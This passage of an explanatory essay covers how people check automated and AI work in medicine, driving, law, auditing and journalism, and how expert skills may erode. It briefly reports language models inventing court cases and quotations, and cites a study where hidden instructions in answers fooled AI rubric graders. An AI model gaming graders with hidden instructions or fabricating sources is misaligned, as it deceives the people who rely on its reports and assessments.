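The expert panel considers overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since some small invasive cancers also grow slowly. The next rounds of screening should help show whether the software finds dangerous cancers earlier. If it does, radiologists should find fewer of them in the same women in those rounds.

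### How many miles it takes

Driving offers more cases than medicine, and people mostly agree on the goal of avoiding crashes. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show they were safe. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

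Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test driving alone before letting the public use the cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has since driven about as far as the lower figure, much of it with passengers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

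Those 270 million miles are enough to compare injuries with those of human drivers, but too few to compare deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the national rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about 200 over that distance. At the 2016 rate, they would have only about three deaths, and automated cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a one in five chance of having one death or none.

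The comparison was not randomised, and Waymo analysed its own cars. The company decides where they drive, and police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, so the result depends on how well the analysts adjusted for such differences. But the figure for human drivers would have to be more than five times too high to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely. On the roads where Waymo has driven most, its cars probably cause fewer injuries than people would.

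The public bore the risk while those miles accumulated. That can be reasonable, because people would otherwise have travelled in cars with human drivers, who also hurt people. The relevant harm is therefore the difference between what driverless cars and human drivers cause. If the driverless cars are safer, waiting for better evidence means more people are injured.

### Failures that an average hides

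On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective action.

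Waymo said that the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway driving elsewhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second freeway halt of the year.

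The construction incidents didn't affect Waymo's injury record because nobody was hurt. Even if people had been hurt, the average might have barely changed. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 18, which is 82% fewer. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 runs through a freeway closure, where the cars are 100 times as likely as a human driver to hurt someone. That adds one crash, so the cars would still have 81% fewer than human drivers, even though they would put anyone repairing the road in serious danger.

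The three cars at Burlingame also show why driverless cars' failures aren't independent. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet share software, so a flaw in it can repeat wherever the same situation comes up, much as a wrong duplicate rule affects every list the script produces. Miles driven on city streets, however many, are therefore weak evidence about freeway closures.

One remedy is to count different kinds of cases separately. Utah's refill pilot requires 250 reviews for each class of drug, since good results with one class could otherwise hide bad results with another. The other remedy is to count events that could have led to harm, such as a car entering a construction closure, without waiting for somebody to get hurt. Experts have to choose the kinds of cases and the warning signs, since a road engineer, for example, would probably think of construction closures before a statistician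 did.

A narrow question can also take much less testing to answer than a broad one. If Waymo fixes the problem, it doesn't need to drive another 270 million miles to test the fix. By the rule of three, 300 varied closures without a failure would show that its cars probably fail at fewer than 1 in 100, and Waymo could set up many of those closures on a closed course. That failure rate could still be far too dangerous for road workers, but 30,000 simulated closures could add to the evidence from the real ones if the simulation is realistic.

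The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. It is less clear whether the restriction makes people safer overall. Many passengers will presumably make the same trips with a human driver, and if Waymo's freeway record is otherwise as good as its overall record, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. The 82% figure can't settle this, but a separate count of injury crashes on freeways could. Until there is enough evidence, it seems reasonable for the department to act on a few clear failures, especially since earlier fixes hadn't worked.

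### When the system changes before the results arrive

MASAI began enrolling women in April 2021 and reported its interval cancer results almost five years later. By then the software had been updated. The trial used version 1.7, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on mammograms from Norway's screening programme, where the researchers already knew which women had developed cancer.

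The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. It did no better on interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found at screening, giving 44.5% of them the highest score compared with 45.0% for the older version. A developer that tested only on cancers found at screening would have thought the newer version clearly better.

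An archive like this greatly shortens the wait for feedback, because researchers can run a new version on old cases whose outcomes are already known. This is a good way to find out whether an update has made the software worse before anyone uses it on patients. It can't replace the trial, though, because it doesn't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

Waymo can replay recorded drives through new software in a similar way, but the results are less certain because other drivers react to what the car does, whereas a mammogram stays the same however the software reads it. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have responded.

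Utah's agreement with Nolla requires any change to the pilot's protocol to be in writing and signed by every party. That protects the evidence only if a new version of the model counts as a change. Suppose Nolla updated its model every month and physicians reviewed 200 prescriptions between updates. Even if they found no errors, they couldn't show that the current version's error rate was below about 1.5%, however long the pilot ran. Combining the reviews of several versions could lower that limit, but only if the physicians had good reason to think each version was at least as safe as the last. For that, they would need their own archive of past patients' photographs and a record of whose skin cleared.

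## Law, finance and journalism, where professionals must judge the result

Lawyers, auditors and journalists have to read the result of automated work and decide whether it is good. Programmers can usually run their tests in minutes, watch the product for faults, and go back to the previous version if something breaks. A lawyer can't test a brief by running it, and a court filing or a front page is hard to take back.

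Waiting for the outcome doesn't help these professionals much in judging the work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong brief can lose because of unfavourable facts or a judge's preferences, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side. An auditor may never learn that accounts they approved were wrong.

These professions rely on older kinds of check. They compare the work with its sources, ask a second person to read it, examine random samples, and hold a named person responsible for mistakes. These checks are good at finding things that shouldn't be in the result, such as a made-up quotation, but much worse at finding what is missing.

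### Invented court cases

Language models sometimes make up court cases and cite them as precedent. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court dealt with such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

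The problem may be easing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. American federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. But some of the recent fall could disappear as more decisions come to light. Charlotin also counts only what a court has discussed, so his database leaves out any invented case that nobody noticed.

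Checking whether a cited case exists takes almost no legal skill. Hicks describes free software from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that checks the citations in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find. When an invented case gets into a filing, it's probably because nobody looked it up.

A second reader doesn't always check either. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue the prosecution of a child, and cited a nonexistent case three times in the written record. The chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The child's lawyers discovered the mistake after prosecutors disclosed the record in October (Bot Mutiny, *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution*, 2026). The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error hadn't changed the outcome.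 According to Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026), it wasn't the first fictitious case the prosecution service had put before that court.

Unlike the chief prosecutor, the child's lawyers had a reason to doubt the record. Litigation has this advantage over most other work because an opponent gains by finding defects. When a company asks an AI agent for a memo on its own tax position, no opponent reads the memo, at least until the tax authority does.

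Courts also punish lawyers for what they sign. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases and committed several other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). In New York, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Such an order makes the lawyer who skipped the check pay for it, which gives lawyers an incentive that many firms lack to check their work.

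Liability works less well when the person who signs a document has had no time to read it. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented legal authorities, but fined only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. The leniency is understandable, but it gives lawyers who receive a brief late less reason to refuse to sign it.

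### What a citation check can't find

Hicks sorts AI's legal mistakes by what would catch them:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| **The cited case doesn't exist** | A lookup in a database |
| **The case is real but doesn't support the point** | A careful reading of the case |
| **A later court has overturned the case** | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with each decision |
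| **The brief drops a good argument or concedes too much** | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Mistakes further down the table probably make up a growing share of the total. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Hicks also describes research by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly or left out strong arguments from earlier filings. Briefs with these flaws can read like ordinary legal writing and cite only real cases.

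Suppose a supplier sues a wholesale firm over an eight-year-old invoice. An AI agent drafts a defence arguing that the goods were faulty and cites six real cases in support, but doesn't mention that the deadline for suing passed two years ago. A lawyer who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is an omission. Every AI reviewer likewise missed certain omissions in Litvak's psychology papers.

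Lawyers could put this omission on a checklist, since deadlines matter in most lawsuits. They would find it harder to foresee that the firm still depends on this supplier and would rather settle than win. The lawyer might know that only from talking with the owner.

Court rules mostly address what is in the brief. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A judge can enforce that rule by looking up the citations. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* argues that it is far harder to establish whether a lawyer used any judgement in a filing that the lawyer signed but a model apparently wrote. A client whose lawyer missed a deadline could sue for malpractice, but only after learning that the deadline existed.

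### Sampling the documents that a search discards

Lawyers have a good way to measure one kind of omission. In American lawsuits, each side must usually hand over the relevant documents it holds, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. Software sorts the emails, and someone then has to find out how many relevant ones it missed.

Suppose the software finds 40,000 relevant documents and discards a million. A lawyer reads a random sample of the discards and judges 1% of them relevant. That sounds like a very low error rate, but 1% of a million is 10,000 missed documents. The recall, here the share of all relevant documents that the software found, is therefore

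40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 10,000) = 80%

The estimate is only as precise as the sample is large. If 1% of the sample is relevant in each case, these are the 95% ranges:

| Discards read | Relevant ones in the sample | Documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 5 | 3,300 to 23,000 | 63% to 92% |
| **2,000** | 20 | 6,100 to 15,400 | 72% to 87% |
| **10,000** | 100 | 8,200 to 12,100 | 77% to 83% |

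Researchers who use AI to screen papers face the same problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on software testing, reports a check of 207 papers that a model had excluded, one of which should have been kept. At that rate, about nine of the 1,860 unchecked exclusions would also be mistakes, but the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about 50.

A widely cited 2018 court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a lawsuit over chicken prices, sets out how lawyers can test a document search. A lawyer who knows the case reads 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded before anyone read them. The lawyer isn't told which group each document came from. Under the order, finding around 70% to 80% of the relevant documents is consistent with an adequate review, but the decision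 also depends on what kind of documents the search missed.

Reading all three piles prevents a serious error in estimating how much the software missed. Suppose junior reviewers chose the 40,000 documents and a senior lawyer, who would accept only 39% of them, reads the discards. By the senior lawyer's standard, the search found 15,600 relevant documents and missed 10,000, so its recall is 61%. Counting all 40,000 as relevant gives the 80% figure, but this applies the juniors' standard to the chosen documents and the senior lawyer's to the discards.

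The order is also right that recall alone can't settle the matter. If one email among a million discards would decide the case, a sample of 2,000 has a 1 in 500 chance of containing it.

### How far lawyers agree on relevance

The figure of 39% comes from a case study in which the law firm Redgrave had junior contract lawyers judge 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. A senior expert independently judged a random 1,000 of them. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that the juniors rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and that the expert accepted only 39% of those the juniors considered relevant.

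Researchers often measure such agreement by *overlap*, the number of documents that both people call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. Here it was 32%. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 16% to 35%. Even when one state archivist judged the same documents twice, his two sets of judgments overlapped by only 60% to 81%. These figures look worse than the 71% agreement between experts in *GDPval* partly because overlap ignores documents that both people reject.

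The disagreement limits what better software can achieve. Redgrave's study reported that a generative AI tool found 88% of the documents the expert wanted, while an older machine-learning process found 64%. But the older process's results included only documents the contract lawyers had approved, and the generative tool's results didn't go through that review. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same filter to the generative tool's results, its figure fell to 59.5%. With that filter, no software could have found much more than 66%, because the contract lawyers would have rejected the rest.

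A human check therefore removed about a third of the documents the expert wanted. It also removed many the expert considered irrelevant, which saves the other side reading time and keeps the company from disclosing more than it has to. Whether those benefits justify the loss depends on the lawsuit. Cormack and Grossman warn that none of the reviewers provides an infallible standard and that two reasonable reviews can disagree.

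Cormack and Grossman also trained a small model on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions. Its overlap with the expert was 36%, slightly higher than the contract lawyers'. This is plausible, because a model that learns from many decisions can smooth out some of the careless ones. But the expert found only 73 relevant documents in the sample, so the difference could easily be chance, and Cormack and Grossman developed the method themselves.

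### Materiality and audit samples

Auditors set a threshold called *materiality* instead of trying to find every error in a company's accounts. Under international auditing standards, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, such as lenders and shareholders.

For example, suppose an auditor examines the wholesale firm's list of unpaid invoices, which adds up to $618,400, and treats $30,000 as material. In a common method, the auditor samples dollars instead of invoices, so that an invoice for $10,000 is ten times as likely to come up as one for $1,000. The rule of three gives the number of dollars to pick:

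3 × 618,400 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 62

The auditor picks 62 dollars from the list, about one in every 10,000, and looks up the invoice each one belongs to. If all 62 are right, the auditor can be 95% confident that the list isn't overstated by $30,000 or more.

An invoice for $4,200 has about a 42% chance of being picked, so the auditor might well notice that the haulier's invoice was on the list twice. The cleaning company's invoice can't be picked, because the script left it off the list. Auditors know about this weakness, so they also look for missing debts in sources such as suppliers' statements and payments the firm makes after the year ends. The lawyers who read a sample of the discards do much the same.

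Even an auditor who found both errors would probably approve the accounts, because the firm does owe $618,400 in total. Which supplier gets $4,200 of that matters little to a shareholder, though it matters a great deal to the cleaning company. An audit is a good check for the people it serves, but the accountant who has to pay the right suppliers can't treat a clean audit as evidence that the list is right.

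Software can now examine every transaction in a ledger, which removes the uncertainty of sampling. It doesn't help with transactions missing from the ledger, and it can flag thousands of unusual entries for the auditor to investigate. New rules from America's audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, cover how auditors should investigate items that software flags and assess the reliability of electronic data from outside the company. The rules apply to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025.

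Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published its first guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. At the same time, it reported that the six largest audit firms generally weren't measuring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. This is surprising, because auditors routinely estimate errors from samples. Each firm could start measuring the effect by checking a sample of its AI-assisted work.

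### When nobody looks up the references

The best-known failure of AI-assisted work at an accounting firm was in a consulting job rather than an audit. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a colleague's book that he had never heard of and that was outside her field.

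The book and several other references didn't exist, and the report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. It said the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

Rudge's expertise mattered here mainly because nobody had done a simpler check. Anyone at Deloitte or the department could have looked for the book in a library catalogue. The corrected report is harder to judge. A reader may wonder why the original cited the missing sources if the recommendations didn't depend on them, but only someone who knows the welfare system can tell whether the recommendations are sound.

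Other large firms have had similar trouble. According to Hale (2026), a major KPMG report on AI contained invented material. Part of the reason may be how firms reward reviewers. *The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) argues that reviewers rewarded for speed will tend to approve whatever they receive, and that firms shouldn't leave checking to junior staff.

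### A newsroom where a person checks every story

Norway's largest newspaper, VG, uses AI on about 200 new articles a day, and people still check every result. Christoph Trattner, who directs a media research centre at the University of Bergen, describes the system in the Fortune article *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (2026). One model generates a suggested headline, search terms and other details for each article, but doesn't write the article itself. A second model checks the suggestions, and in October it rejected about one in six across the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

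Trattner wanted to know what the human check costs and concluded that it is cheap for whoever did the work. His evidence comes from another paper, Bergens Tidende, whose reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day. AI writes a short version of each finished story. The paper's development editor gave Trattner these estimates:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| **Reporter writes the short version by hand** | 3 to 5 minutes |
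| **Reporter checks the AI's short version** | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| **Editor checks it as well** | 1 to 2 minutes |

By these figures a reporter saves one to five minutes per story, or 15 to 100 minutes a day for the whole paper. If editors wouldn't otherwise read short versions written by reporters, the extra minute or two they spend could use up much of that saving. The editor also guessed that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the main point.

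Nobody timed any of this or planted errors to see how many the reporters would catch. Trattner acknowledges this, and also discloses that Bergens Tidende and VG's owner help fund his centre. The claim is still believable, because a reporter who has just spent a day on a story knows what happened and who said what, and so will notice a wrong name or a missing point immediately.

But the reporter can check so quickly only because a person did the reporting. The table doesn't include the time the reporter spent learning what a right answer looks like, because the reporting required it anyway. If AI also gathered the facts and wrote the article, nobody at the paper would have that knowledge, and checking would mean reading the documents and ringing the sources again. An accountant who had reconciled the ledgers by hand could also check the script's list in a minute, but doing that work would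 make the script unnecessary. The consultants who did best on the case that GPT-4 got wrong had also worked through the interviews themselves.

Trattner's finding supports using AI for a small last step after people have done the rest of the work. It doesn't show that checking still takes little effort when AI takes over the earlier steps, and evidence from offices suggests that it doesn't. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang describe companies where someone who knows little about a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. Reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on such a document and now do more than 80%. These proportions are rough because they come from a panel discussion with managers, but they fit the reverse of Trattner's case, in which reviewers have more to do because people did less of the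 earlier work.

A small local paper, Fjell-Ljom, has tried AI on a wider range of tasks, including drafts, press releases and summaries of documents. Vold (2026), in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, reports that over several hundred pieces of work the models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, and lost important context. Several times, a summary of minutes contained quotations although the minutes had none. Their content wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said those words.

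Adding a step in which the model checked the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. The paper runs its model on its own computer so that the model can't change without notice, and leaves every editorial decision to a person. It hasn't yet built tests to repeat whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

Larger newspapers may have rules for such checks that smaller ones don't know about. An adviser who helps Norwegian newspapers with AI thinks local newsrooms know the least about the guidelines (Silvola, 2026, *– Opplever ofte at ingen i redaksjonen vet*).

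### What experts can write down

All three professions can turn some of what an expert checks into a rule that a machine or a beginner can apply:

| | Possible to write as a test | Still needs someone who knows the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Whether a case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the brief leaves out the client's best argument |
| **Finance** | Whether totals match and invoices appear twice | Whether an estimate of bad debts is reasonable, or a debt is missing |
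| **Journalism** | Whether each quotation and figure is in the source | Whether the story misses the main point |

The tests in the middle column compare the result with something that already exists, such as a database of cases or the minutes of a meeting. In the right-hand column, the expert first has to work out what to compare the result with.

Many organisations try to close this gap with a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. For example, a rubric for the defence against the old invoice might give five points for raising the deadline and take away three for citing a case that doesn't exist. Once experts have written a rubric, other people or an AI model can apply it to any number of drafts.

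Yang and colleagues tested how well rubrics capture lawyers' judgement. They took 30 tasks from Harvey's private collection, such as revising a contract clause, and had Claude Opus 4.6 produce answers at three levels of quality by changing its instructions. Practising lawyers then scored answers with rubrics that other legal experts had written, and also picked the better answer from pairs.

The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubrics did. On a scale where 1 means the right order every time and 0 means no relation, the comparisons averaged 0.91 and the rubrics 0.15. The comparisons also took less than half the time. The difference was smaller for single judgements, where comparisons favoured the answer that was meant to be better 67% of the time and rubrics 54%. So many comparisons together can be reliable even though one lawyer's comparison is not very reliable.

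This suggests that experienced lawyers recognise quality that they haven't managed to put into criteria. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, objects that the test favoured comparisons. Changing the instructions made the answers better or worse in every respect, so an overall impression was enough to rank them. Real answers differ in which issues they deal with, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers beforehand either.

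The objection is a good one. Another weakness is that comparisons show only which of two drafts is better, while anyone who has to accept or reject a draft needs to know whether it is good enough. If both drafts of a defence leave out the deadline, a lawyer can pick the better one and still lose the case. Comparisons also don't produce reasons, which a client or a disappointed exam candidate may be entitled to.

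*LegalRewardBench* (2026) combines the two methods. People with legal training wrote rubrics, a model used them to score answers to questions without a checkable solution, and a person then judged each pair of answers against the rubric. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the person agreed with the automatic scores. This gives a cleaner set of examples but removes the cases where a lawyer's judgement differs from the rubric, and those cases would show what the rubric lacks.

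A draft can also be made to score well on a written rubric without being good. *SoK* cites a study in which instructions hidden in an answer fooled rubric-based automated graders in 57% of attempts on average. A firm can guard against this by having a lawyer read a sample of high-scoring drafts without looking at the rubric.

Experts can keep improving a rubric by adding whatever they find missing. After finding a brief that omits a deadline, a firm can check every later brief for deadlines with almost no extra effort, as Fjell-Ljom began checking quotations after its editors had seen invented ones. But someone who knows the field has to notice each kind of omission before anyone can add it to the rubric.

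## Will there be enough people able to judge?

A law firm can add missed deadlines to its rubric only after somebody notices one, and people mostly learn to notice such problems by doing the work. The accountant with the two ledgers probably knows that two suppliers can bill the same sum on the same day from having seen it happen while reconciling ledgers by hand. If an agent does the reconciling from now on, the junior who takes over when the accountant retires may never have learned this.

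The American research institute Brookings (2026) argues that today's productivity gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed, so the gains may not outlast that generation. People may learn less when AI does the work, experts may lose skills they no longer use, and firms may stop hiring beginners. Researchers have studied all three risks, but very little of their evidence measures how well people can check a machine's work.

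### Operators who stopped operating

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described an early version of the problem in industrial plants, where a computer handled routine control and a human operator watched it, ready to step in. Skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who once ran the plant well by hand may no longer be able to. Yet the operator has to step in when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than running the plant on a normal day.

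Operators could also lose their understanding of the plant. Bainbridge thought that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works, and that without practice they forget much of what they learn in a classroom. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand. She feared that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators wouldn't have. Operators get little practice when automation works well, so she concluded that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training.

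Some of this doesn't apply to the accountant, who can leave a supplier list until tomorrow, while a plant operator may have only seconds to act. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. But the loss of knowledge is just as serious for the accountant, who needs to know what could be wrong even with plenty of time to check.

### The missing junior loop and the codifier's curse

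Catalini and colleagues wrote an equation for how the stock of human experience changes over time:

change in experience = δ × study^γ × (work + σ × practice)^(1 − γ) − d × experience

Study, work and practice are the hours people spend in education, on the job and in simulations. γ is how much theory matters compared with doing, σ is how realistic the simulations are on a scale from 0 to 1, δ is how fast people learn, and d is the share of experience that disappears each year.

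Study can't replace work in this equation, because the two are multiplied together. If people neither do the work nor practise it in simulations, they gain no experience however long they study. At a loss of 5% a year, half of the existing experience would be gone in 14 years. Catalini and colleagues call this the *missing junior loop*. Each firm has a reason not to train juniors, since an agent costs less and a trained junior may leave for a competitor.

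In the equation, hours spent checking add nothing to experience, which seems too pessimistic. An accountant who compares 24 lists a day with suppliers' statements sees many more kinds of error than one who spends the day compiling a single list, and the statements show which lists were wrong. Checking might therefore meet Bainbridge's condition that people use their knowledge and find out whether it worked.

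Catalini and colleagues also describe a *codifier's curse*. When an expert corrects an agent, scores its work or writes a rubric, the result becomes data that can train the next agent to do without the expert. Experts as a group might be better off keeping their knowledge to themselves, but an expert who refuses to share it loses the fee to another who accepts.

The curse makes experts less scarce as well as less valuable, because people have fewer errors to find as machines learn to catch them. A shortage arises only if the supply of experts falls faster than the need for them. That could happen if machines learn to catch all the familiar errors, firms stop training experts because they see no reason to, and a new kind of error then appears.

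### What people learn when AI does the work

In a trial at Anthropic, researchers randomly assigned 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to work with or without an AI assistant. All knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio and then took a quiz without AI. The assistant could write the correct code if asked.

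Engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The assistant's users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Engineers without the assistant had made more errors while working, and the researchers suspect that fixing them was good practice.

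The researchers also grouped people by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had it write the code, then asked about the code** | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| **Asked for code and explanations together** | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| **Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves** | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| **Had it write everything** | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
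| **Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding** | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| **Relied on it to debug or check their code** | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who relied on it to check their code may have scored worst because they were already struggling. Still, the seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the people without AI.

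The quiz tested the skills needed for a process check of code. An accountant who checks the supplier lists a script produces may lose nothing by never learning to write the script. Handing over the reconciling itself is a greater risk, because doing it teaches people what a correct list looks like.

Later studies have found similar losses. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had worked with AI scored 41% on a quiz about what they had just submitted, while those who had worked without it scored 53%. The gap was the same 48 hours later. Only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a smaller effect among 585 people who solved fraction problems. After the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it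 solved 71% of the final problems, and the others solved 77%.

A manager could easily miss such losses. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people consistently did better with AI than they did afterwards without it. A junior who hands in excellent work with an agent's help may therefore be a poor choice to check the agent.

AI can also teach. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half of the groups were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 63.5% and the rest scored 56.3%. A week later, the scores were 53.9% and 50%.

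Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9% had it do the work for them. That 9% got much higher marks on their essays than students without AI, but the advantage had disappeared when they wrote another essay without help a week later. Students in the lab also had little else to do with any time AI saved them, whereas people at work can move on to something else. Contractor and Reyes warn that their results don't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

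The way people use AI probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial with about 1,000 secondary school students, in which practising with unrestricted GPT-4 raised practice results by 48% but lowered later exam results by 17%. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did better on the exam than those with the unrestricted one. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards having AI explain or prompt rather than answer, and later test scores rose in four of them.

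### Experts who work with AI for months

People who already have a skill might lose it. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software, some in the three months before it was introduced and the rest in the three months after. They reported that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

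If the software caused this fall, it matters a lot for checking, because a doctor who misses growths when working alone is unlikely to notice when the software misses one. But the study was observational, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. For example, the doctors may have been busier, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas.

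A randomised trial with patent lawyers found the opposite. David Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 lawyers at 11 American firms an AI tool for three months, then tested everyone without it. According to *Human Advancement* (2026), a summary of the results in the newsletter The Signal, the lawyers who had used AI did better by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average lawyer to about the 63rd percentile. Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, shows that the tool could criticise patent claims as well as draft them, and that the lawyers were trained to use it. The investigators included staff from Google, which sells AI.

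Most of the improvement that lasted without AI was among the senior lawyers. The juniors had improved most while they had the tool, but without it more of them did well and more did poorly. So the trial is more reassuring about today's experts than about their successors. It suggests that people need some grounding in a field before AI can teach them much about it.

The two studies differ in design and in what the AI did. Colonoscopy software marks a growth, so a doctor might search the image less carefully. A lawyer given a draft claim still has to read it and decide what to change, which is closer to checking automated work and may keep the skill in use. Nobody has tested this explanation.

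### Fewer beginners

Payroll records give the most detailed picture of entry-level jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and sorts occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

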